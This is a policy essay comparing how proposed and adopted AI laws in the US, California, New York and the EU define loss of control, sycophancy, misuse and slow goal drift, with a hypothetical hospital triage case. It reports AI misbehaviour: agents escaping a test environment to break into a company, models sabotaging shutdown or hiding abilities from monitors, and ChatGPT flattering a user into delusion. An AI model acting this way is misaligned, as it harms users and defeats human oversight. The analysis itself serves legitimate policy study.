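Hearings and committee reports are not binding, so if talk of rogue AI has unbalanced the law, the signs should be in which failures the legal texts define, what triggers a duty and what remedy follows. Members of Congress proposed a series of bills on loss of control in 2025 and 2026, and California, New York and the European Union have adopted their own rules.

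### Degrees of loss of control

These texts are hard to compare because "loss of control" has no settled meaning. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research looked for a definition that officials could use and didn't find one. Definitions from other industries were little help. In car safety, the term can refer to a vehicle turning away from the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity to someone gaining unauthorized access to personal data.

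Stix and colleagues therefore proposed three degrees, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and is difficult but possible to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The Hugging Face break-in was probably a deviation, since the known damage was small and OpenAI was able to switch the models off. Stix and colleagues worry that without such distinctions, people will raise false alarms over minor events and make the whole danger seem speculative.

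A slow failure is harder to classify under rules written for loss of control. Suppose a hospital group uses a leading AI model to choose which patients its nurses phone each day, and managers tell it to reduce spending on emergency care. Each month, the model adjusts its choices to the latest figures. It gradually learns that some very ill patients distrust hospitals and rarely come in, so phoning them saves little money, and it stops selecting them. After two years, spending is down and the managers are pleased, but 14 people have died who would have lived if a nurse had phoned them.

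One new instruction would stop the harm, which suggests a deviation, but 14 deaths are much more serious than an inconvenience. The scale measures how hard it is to interrupt a harm once people know about it, and in this case nobody knew. Stix and colleagues also leave gradual human disempowerment out of their scheme because it is so uncertain.

The hospital case is a useful test of a legal text because it involves misspecification and drift but nothing like an AI rebellion. The managers wanted healthier patients who needed less emergency care, but they asked only for lower spending.

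### The "kill switch" bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23. It would apply to companies that sell access to an AI system, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and used more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system, cut off its users or shut it down completely.

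A company would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from monitoring
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

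If the Department of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, it could order the company to take proportionate action, including a shutdown. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request wouldn't suspend the order. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating an order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system would take in about $1.4 million a day, so even the smaller fine could exceed its daily revenue.

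The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers the pursuit of any unintended goal and sets no minimum level of risk or harm. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, summarized it more narrowly as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. Read literally, the bill treats some sycophancy as loss of control, because a chatbot that has learned to seek its users' approval instead of helping them is pursuing an unintended goal. The bill would also cover the boat-racing program if a large company had spent $100 million on it and released it to the public.

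A court might read the definition more narrowly, because judges often interpret general words in light of the examples beside them. The four examples that follow this definition are much closer to rebellion than to flattery: a system that disobeys instructions in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, subverts monitoring or shutdown, or gains access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

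The hospital's model could qualify in two ways. First, the managers didn't intend it to neglect anyone, more than ten people died, and the bill doesn't require the deaths to happen at once. Second, the managers wanted savings through better health, but the model pursued savings alone, which is arguably an unintended goal. The developer's lawyers would reply that the model lowered spending, as the managers had asked.

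The bill might do little for the patients even if that argument failed. Its duties would apply to the company that sells the model, but the hospital group wrote the instruction and holds the medical records. The seller might never learn of the deaths, and without a report, the department probably wouldn't either.

#### The incidents it was supposed to address

According to a press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in. But the bill excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. Hugging Face could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test environment and broke into a real company, but the bill's text doesn't settle this.

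The draft's date may explain the gap. The printed text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The headlines about a rogue model helped Lieu present the bill, but they can't have shaped the definitions in that draft.

The other incident involved two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted them in June after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The concern there was misuse, which the bill addresses by requiring companies to be able to suspend accounts that pose a risk of breaking the law. But the department could issue an order only after a covered incident, and weak safeguards don't count as one. As written, the bill might not have authorized a shutdown in either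 case its sponsors cited.

In August, Lieu's office was pushing for the bill to pass within the year. By mid-September, House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that there would be no action on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### Josh Hawley's two bills

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025, long before the Hugging Face incident. The bill, which went to the Senate Commerce Committee, would set up a program in the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and study "adverse AI incidents".

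The bill's definition of an adverse incident includes loss of control, but also the risk that an adversary will turn a system into a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A court might read the "and" in that last phrase as requiring erosion of all three at once. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the definition also covers scheming, such as deceiving human operators or hiding true capabilities.

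The bill's definition of loss of control, as Stix and colleagues quote it, is also broad. It includes a system that disobeys instructions, breaks rules, exceeds its intended scope, pursues goals that people didn't intend or is harmfully unpredictable. The clause on unintended goals could cover the hospital case. It has no minimum number of deaths, and the managers' intentions would count because the definition includes operators as well as designers.

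The remedy fits that case less well. Developers would have to take part in testing or pay at least $1 million a day, according to the legislative tracking site BillTrack50. But testers would receive the model without the instruction that a hospital might give it three years later. They could usefully learn how the model generally responds to careless instructions, but they wouldn't see the monthly figures. The Energy Department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for a permanent system, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Those provisions suit a subject on which the evidence is still weak.

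Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. Blumenthal urged support for the bill again at the "Rogue AI" hearing on September 30.

#### Liability for hacking

Hawley's newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, written with the Democrat Chris Murphy, is much narrower. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes its main clauses, which would amend the federal hacking law. An operator could face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage through hacking. A developer could face both for failing to take reasonable precautions if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

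The second rule would largely remove the problem of intent that lawyers raised after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, so it could hardly deny knowing that they might be able to hack. The two sides would instead argue in court over whether OpenAI's isolation and monitoring were reasonable. The bill also covers some misuse. Roll Call reports that Hawley wanted criminal penalties to apply to users who deploy agents to commit crimes.

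But the hospital's model doesn't break into any computer, so the bill wouldn't help its patients' families. They would have to rely on older law, such as negligence.

### Rules already adopted

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. These incidents include loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The other two kinds are unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk.

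The law defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have evaded control, given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The hospital deaths don't fit any of these descriptions, and they weren't a single incident. They might still count as loss of control causing death, because the law never defines "loss of control". But a judge who gave the phrase its ordinary meaning would probably decide that they don't, because the managers could have switched the model off at any time.

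New York's RAISE Act has much the same aim but a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The hospital's model acts on request, so even the earlier version would have been a poor fit.

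The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues observe that this definition, unlike the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, doesn't require the loss to be irreversible. The code can therefore apply to partial failures as well as to extinction. But its definition of loss of control doesn't cover the hospital managers' failure, because they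 were always able to direct their model and directed it badly.

The table compares the texts. The judgments about which degrees each text would cover, and about the hospital case, are interpretations, and a court might disagree with them.

| Text | Degrees of loss of control it reaches | Main remedy | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Deviation and bounded; strict only through early warning signs | Ability to shut down, incident reports, government orders | Probably covered, but hard to detect |
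| AI Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | All three | Compulsory testing | Arguably covered, but testing might miss it |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (proposed) | Any that involves hacking | Criminal and civil liability | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Mainly bounded and strict; deviation if someone is hurt | Published safety plans, incident reports | Probably not covered |
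| EU code of practice | All three | Risk assessment and mitigation before and after release | Not covered as loss of control |

Regulators can only deal with strict loss of control before it happens, because human extinction would leave no one to report it or respond. This is the best argument for the kill switch bill's low threshold. If a system sabotaged an order to shut down, the government could act before anyone was hurt. But it might also flood the department with reports about trivial unintended goals, much as Stix and colleagues fear.

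Their own advice depends less on classifying the failure. They recommend asking whether a system is used in a high-stakes setting, which resources it can reach and what it may do without approval, then restricting it to what the task requires. A hospital following this advice might not let a model drop patients from its list unless a nurse agreed. That would have helped, even though the target would still have been wrong.

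The real healthcare software on which the hospital case is loosely based would fall outside most of these texts for a simpler reason, which is that it was far too small. The kill switch bill, the testing bill, the state laws and the European code all apply to systems that take enormous computing power to train. These thresholds make sense for dangers that come with advanced abilities, but they exclude much of the software that can harm people through a badly chosen target. Changing "rogue" to a more neutral word wouldn't bring that software under the rules.

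### What sponsors said and what they wrote

The publicity for the kill switch bill uses the metaphors that critics dislike. In his office's press release, Lieu warned that AI systems "can go rogue". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted people to keep "both hands firmly on the wheel" and a foot ready at the brake. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network called brakes "the reason cars go fast".

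The bill's remedy reflects the metaphor, since it requires an off switch and gives the government the power to use it. But the operative clauses are milder than the title suggests. They require the government to consider smaller steps first, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or returning to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version might have helped the hospital patients, if anyone had known when the trouble began. The government must also consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure.

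The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on September 9, has a wider gap between its title and its text. In his press release, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Gottheimer complained of agents "running loose" with "no person at the wheel" and promised to put humans back in the driver's seat. The bill calls for guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, on listing the agents in a computer network, verifying who built them, monitoring them and withdrawing their access. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them.

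A supporter from the security company Palo Alto Networks called the same proposal the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", a much more accurate name. The planned monitoring would look for data theft and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Both can be forms of misuse. The hospital's model would pass every check, because it would be on the list, come from a known company and stay within its approved limits.

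Hawley and Blumenthal changed how they argued for the same AI testing bill. In 2025, FedScoop quoted Hawley saying that national security, civil liberties and labor protections must not "take a back seat to AI". By September 2026, he and Blumenthal were writing to congressional leaders about "rogue AI agent swarms", according to Solender. The bill they wanted brought to a vote still covered civil liberties and jobs, so their warnings about rogue AI served to promote protections against several other dangers.

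Senator Mark Warner did something similar with a bill on AI agents. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face incident when he introduced the bill on July 21, but had already published a discussion draft on June 29. According to a summary by the office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), the draft proposed a federal registry of trusted agents, privacy rules, and a duty for agents to act transparently in a user's best interest. That duty comes closer to addressing flattery than anything else in these bills, but it wouldn't help the patients, because the model's user is the hospital.

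Solender writes that "doomsday warnings" had given new life to existing proposals. The dates of these bills support that account, since legislators had written them before the alarm drew attention to them. The larger FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte were promoting at the same time, also seems to draw more on earlier law than on news coverage. Its text (2026), dated July 22, lists almost the same four critical safety incidents as California's law, though it counts loss of control even when no one is injured.

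Alarm can also provoke resistance. The week Hawley and Blumenthal's letter became public, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. He preferred a voluntary commitment that AI executives signed at the end of the month, and he called it "morally binding", according to Roll Call.

#### Where the text matches the rhetoric

Two proposals fit the critics' description better. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to stop companies from building what Sanders's office called "machines humans cannot control". It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had written safety rules. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would also create a Cabinet-level department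 for AI. According to MeriTalk, a company that broke the ban could face dissolution, and a person up to 20 years in prison. These remedies are as drastic as the language, though both may follow from a belief that superintelligence might be impossible to control. The safety rules written during the pause might also cover more ordinary failures.

The clearest case is the AI Research and Threat Assessment Act. In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, Rep. Sherman's office explains that the bill is about the possibility that AI will become a "creature" with its own objectives, rather than about AI as a tool in human hands. Its sponsor deliberately sets misuse aside to focus on loss of control.

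Many of the other sponsors described much the same threat but proposed different remedies. After the Hugging Face incident, Lieu wanted a shutdown power, Gottheimer an inventory, Warner a registry and Hawley liability. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz, who spoke of agents already escaping and doing harm, tried with Warner and Andy Kim to force a vote on a federal safety board and government access to new models before release. The variety of these proposals suggests that the word "rogue" did not determine the remedy.

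None of these headline remedies deals directly with what companies reward in training, and neither do the proposals at the "Rogue AI" hearing. A safety board could take up the subject, and a developer facing liability would have a reason to. But both would have to do so on their own initiative, because the sponsors were talking about what agents do after training has gone wrong.

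## Laws, lawsuits and orders on sycophancy, chatbot harm and misuse

The gaps in the loss-of-control bills would matter less if other laws covered flattery, misuse and badly chosen goals. From August 2025 to December 2026, state attorneys general, California's legislature, the US Commerce Department and the European Union each acted on at least one of these failures. These actions count against the critics' claim, which holds only if regulators neglect such failures. The measures on sycophancy are the easiest to judge because OpenAI has explained in some detail what caused its best-known case.

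### How approval becomes flattery

Companies finish training a chatbot by rewarding replies that score well, much as OpenAI rewarded its agents for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and pleases users. Users often like replies that agree with them, so a model can raise its score by flattering them. This is a form of misspecification, because the company wants the model to help users but partly rewards it for pleasing them.

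Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can either reply honestly or flatter the user. The company's main reward signal gives the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows how the combined scores change as the weight on users' ratings increases.

| Weight of users' ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---:|---:|---:|
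| 0% | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 15% | 0.755 | 0.730 |
| 30% | 0.710 | 0.760 |

Training favors honesty as long as the ratings count for less than 20%. A team that raised their weight from zero to 15% would see no problem in its tests. A second team that separately tested another 15-point increase would see no problem either, but the two changes together would raise the weight to 30% and teach the model to flatter.

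In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

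OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it. User approval had helped cause the flattery and then helped it pass the final check.

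OpenAI's launch checks also included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", and the most advanced models were also tested for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tests for deception mostly tracked progress and didn't block launches. The critics would expect OpenAI to neglect sycophancy, but its tests concentrated on misuse rather than rogue AI. After the rollback, the company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch.

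### The attorneys general's letter

State attorneys general (2025) addressed the problem that December in a letter to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They described a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". They wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model according to people's judgments of its replies, can make the model more sycophantic in ways its developer didn't intend if the feedback has too much influence.

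The letter made 16 demands, nine of which mention sycophancy. The companies were to test for sycophantic outputs before release, recall products they couldn't fix, log incidents publicly and notify users who had been exposed. They were also to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and make named executives responsible for sycophancy. The testing would have filled the gap OpenAI found in its own launch checks.

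None of the demands limits how much weight companies may give to users' approval. The closest would require companies to train everyone who provides human feedback in their policies on sycophancy. That could improve the judgment of paid raters, but the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update came from ordinary users, whom a company can't realistically train. Another demand would have companies publish the changes they make to training after they detect a problem.

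The attorneys general therefore traced the flattery to training but mostly asked for tests, warnings and records. That may be sensible, because a legal limit on the weight could easily be wrong. In the example above, 15% is safe with one mixture of signals but might be dangerous with another. A test of the finished model would catch the flattery whatever its cause.

In the letter, which was not legally binding, the attorneys general asked for a commitment by January 16, 2026, and warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be violating existing laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy. They also cited newer state laws, such as Vermont's, which gives businesses a duty of care towards children who use their online services, and Maryland's, which requires companies to assess their products' effects on children. These laws could cover a flattering chatbot,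 but only when the user is a child.

The letter's definition of sycophancy is almost identical to the one in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o case. Some of its demands also closely resemble recommendations that Georgetown Law (2025) published five weeks earlier, including one for regular, formal assessments of products' effects on children. So a technical term that doesn't suggest rogue AI seems to have reached officials, probably through policy researchers. The letter doesn't include one of Georgetown's more technical recommendations, that companies run experiments on whether a chatbot with a long memory of its users becomes more sycophantic.

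### California's law on companion chatbots

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) two weeks after he signed the state's law on catastrophic AI risk. SB 243 covers "companion chatbots", defined as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt, but a general chatbot that people also talk to as a friend would probably count.

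Operators' main duty is to maintain "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

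These duties address some of the worst effects of sycophancy but not its cause. The law doesn't mention flattery, reward signals or training. It wouldn't have required OpenAI to test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy, and it doesn't prohibit a chatbot from repeatedly praising a ruinous business plan.

Legislators strengthened the bill's protocol for suicidal thoughts but weakened its audit requirement. The earlier draft analyzed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee required a protocol only for suicidal thoughts that users expressed, while the final version also covers what the chatbot itself produces. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support because of this change and its exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

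From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that these reports will contain no personal information about users. A low number could mean that few users were in distress, or that the chatbot failed to recognize those who were. A chatbot that always agreed with its users might well miss signs of distress, and its low figures would make it look safe. An outside auditor could check for missed cases by reading a sample of conversations.

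### The states' lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) uses the term "sycophancy" and alleges that "this feature was designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". Florida argues that longer conversations gave OpenAI more training data and more paying subscribers.

One of its examples is Allan Brooks, who had never finished high school. Over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a mathematical discovery that broke modern cryptography. When he asked whether the discovery was real, ChatGPT assured him it was. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

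Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had also signed the December letter, which treated sycophancy as possibly unintended, but the complaint calls it purposeful. Adler's figures show how often ChatGPT flattered Brooks, but not whether OpenAI wanted it to. OpenAI describes the GPT-4o update as a mistake, though it has an obvious reason to do so. If flattery is a deliberate feature, a court can order OpenAI to remove it, but if it is a side effect of several reward signals, OpenAI would also have to check for it each time it changed those signals.

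The orders Florida requested don't mention training. One would stop OpenAI from "continuing to misrepresent or fail to warn of the risks of ChatGPT". OpenAI could obey it by changing its advertising and adding a warning. Others concern young children's data. But Florida also argues that ChatGPT has a defective design, and that OpenAI could have built a chatbot without the harmful features. If Florida wins on that point, the damages would give OpenAI a strong reason to change what it rewards in training.

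On June 12, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* that the states demanded records on how the company keeps users engaged and how it treats minors and older people, and asked about sycophancy. The response could show how much weight OpenAI had given to users' approval and what its staff knew about the effects, though the subpoena itself doesn't change the product.

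#### After the Hugging Face break-in

If alarm about rogue AI displaced concern about chatbots, we would expect the states to have lost interest in sycophancy that summer. Some did turn to the break-in at first. In August, 15 state attorneys general (2026) wrote to Altman that OpenAI had "unleashed" a model that broke into several computer networks. Like Salvaggio's "off leash", "unleashed" implies that the company is partly to blame.

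On October 14, eight states sued OpenAI, mainly over ChatGPT. Six of them had signed the August letter. Iowa said in its suit that ChatGPT had given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states accused OpenAI of designing the chatbot to be "overly agreeable" so that people would trust it and use it for longer. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

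The eight suits are weaker evidence of widespread concern than their number suggests. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states used the same lawyers and that the complaints contained large identical passages.

Arkansas used the break-in as further evidence against OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, reports that the state's complaint covers suicide, delusions and bad medical advice, as well as agents that broke out of their test environments. The headline of Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) mentions both the agents and the harm to children. In these suits, at least, concern about rogue AI added to concern about chatbots.

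The remedies are less evenly balanced. Arkansas wants fines, refunds and damages for past harm, but its most drastic requests in Stan's account are about advanced models. It wants OpenAI to stop testing them until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and it wants a ban on self-improving models until OpenAI shows that they will act in line with human values. Neither request would specifically require OpenAI to change how it rewards its chatbot.

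Florida had combined the two subjects before the break-in. In its June complaint, the state criticized OpenAI for promising a fifth of its computing power to research on an AI that might "act helpful but then betray humanity", then providing only 1–2%. Florida used this description of scheming to argue that a company careless about extinction would be careless about teenagers too. In September, the state asked the court to halt development of ChatGPT while the case continued (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The order would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026).

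No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. But nine states have sued over harms that include sycophancy, so it is hard to describe these harms as neglected.

### Misuse

Misuse drew quicker and more forceful action. On December 2, 2026, a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse began to apply across the European Union. The European Commission announced it in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU added the ban to the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force only that July.

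This ban addresses the cause of the harm more directly than California's chatbot law does. A nudification app is harmful when it works as advertised, so banning it removes the means of abuse as well as punishing the user. That approach suits products with one obviously abusive purpose, but it would be much harder to apply to a voice-cloning program, which both fraudsters and film studios might use.

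Possible misuse also prompted the US Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, one of the two incidents Lieu's office cited for the kill switch bill. On June 12, the day of the 42-state subpoena, the department imposed export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the company had to withdraw its two most advanced models and that both returned on July 1. The order covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the reported weakness was in Fable 5.

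The US government compelled a company to withdraw its best models over misuse a month before the summer's best-known "rogue" incident became public. This is strong evidence against the idea that officials overlook misuse because they are thinking about rogue AI, though it doesn't show that the response was proportionate.

An executive order that June also called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use that time to test whether a model helps with weapons, has hidden goals or flatters users. Outsiders can't tell which tests they chose, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the arrangement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

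### Failures that build up slowly

Fewer of these measures address badly chosen goals. In the invented hospital group example, the model gradually stopped selecting some very ill patients for phone calls, but there was no abusive user and no alarming conversation to report. A useful rule would require someone to keep checking how the system performs after release.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Their providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance after release, and organizations that use the systems must monitor them too. The Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect the data the system later learns from. The hospital's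 model might create such a loop, because once it stopped choosing certain patients, it would collect even less evidence that a call could help them.

These duties depend mainly on how a system is used rather than the computing power used to build it, so they can apply to the small, ordinary software that the loss-of-control bills leave out. It is still unclear whether they cover the hospital case. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare, and some medical devices also qualify, but a private hospital's phone list might not fit any of these.

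Monitoring would also have to measure the right thing. If the hospital group had tracked only its spending, two years of careful monitoring would have shown steady success. The group would have found the problem only by comparing the health of the patients its nurses phoned with that of the patients they didn't.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, a delay of 16 months. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from August 2, 2028, a delay of a year.

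The amendment that postponed these duties also introduced the nudification ban. Legislators acted quickly against an obvious abuse but gave companies more time before they had to check for less visible failures. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, largely because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. That was eight months before the Hugging Face break-in, so talk of rogue agents can't have prompted the proposal.

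The EU wrote these duties, so its legislators were able to prepare for mundane failures. The postponement shows that such rules are easy to put off even after legislators have thought of them.

### The words that got officials' attention

Officials mostly learned about harmful chatbots through stories about children. In August 2025, a group of attorneys general told AI companies to end "predatory" interactions with children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). They were responding to documents showing that Meta had approved chatbots that engaged in sexualized roleplay with children as young as eight. Many of the same attorneys general signed the letter on sycophancy less than four months later.

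That second letter begins by listing harms to people of all ages, including the deaths of a 76-year-old man and an 83-year-old woman. But the Iowa attorney general's office announced it under the headline *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). When Iowa sued in October 2026, Bird accused technology companies of using children as "lab rats", according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026).

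Earlier litigation over social media also gave the states a way to describe the problem. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those the states had just settled with Meta. Levy reports that the $18 billion settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. Florida also alleged that ChatGPT encouraged compulsive use. Lawyers who had spent years arguing that a product was addictive could make a similar argument about a chatbot that always agreed with its users.

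These stories probably also influenced what the law covers. California's law addresses suicide, sex and the time minors spend with chatbots, all of which feature in the cases that parents had made public. It does little for an adult like Allan Brooks, who survived and for a while was very happy with the product. An attorney general would have no obvious victim to name if the harm were even milder, such as a chatbot making millions of people slightly too confident in their own opinions.

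Misuse has its own vivid terms, such as "nudification", which describes what the software does to somebody. People can see why it is wrong without a theory of machine motives. The AI Act's terms for gradual failures, such as "post-market monitoring", are accurate but hard to picture.

Officials acted on rogue agents, chatbots that encouraged suicide and fake nude images. They did less about everyday flattery and postponed the rules on gradual failures. This is roughly what the availability heuristic would predict. Officials may therefore be neglecting undramatic failures, including undramatic forms of sycophancy, rather than all failures other than rogue AI.

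However, legislators might have delayed the rules on monitoring even if every voter could picture the hospital's missing phone calls. Those rules apply to thousands of businesses, need technical standards and cost money to follow. A ban on one kind of app is easier to pass because it is short and few respectable companies will oppose it.

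## Counts of the risks that governance documents name

Both sides of this dispute can find a bill or a lawsuit that supports them, but a count of every document in a large collection leaves less room for choosing only favorable examples. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University produced such a count by having a language model sort about 1,000 governance documents according to the risks they mention.

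### Sorting the documents

The documents come from the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, or AGORA, which Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. AGORA includes laws, bills, executive orders and standards, but only if they directly and substantively address AI. A general law on fraud or medical devices usually doesn't qualify, even if it applies to AI systems.

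The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, supplied the 24 risk categories from the AI Risk Repository. Migineishvili and colleagues also used the repository for their study of state committees.

The model scored each document from 1 to 3 in every category. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk, a 2 means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and a 3 means it sets out clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more. To count as covering a risk, a document has to discuss the risk itself. A bill that creates an oversight board, for example, doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it also describes how oversight might fail.

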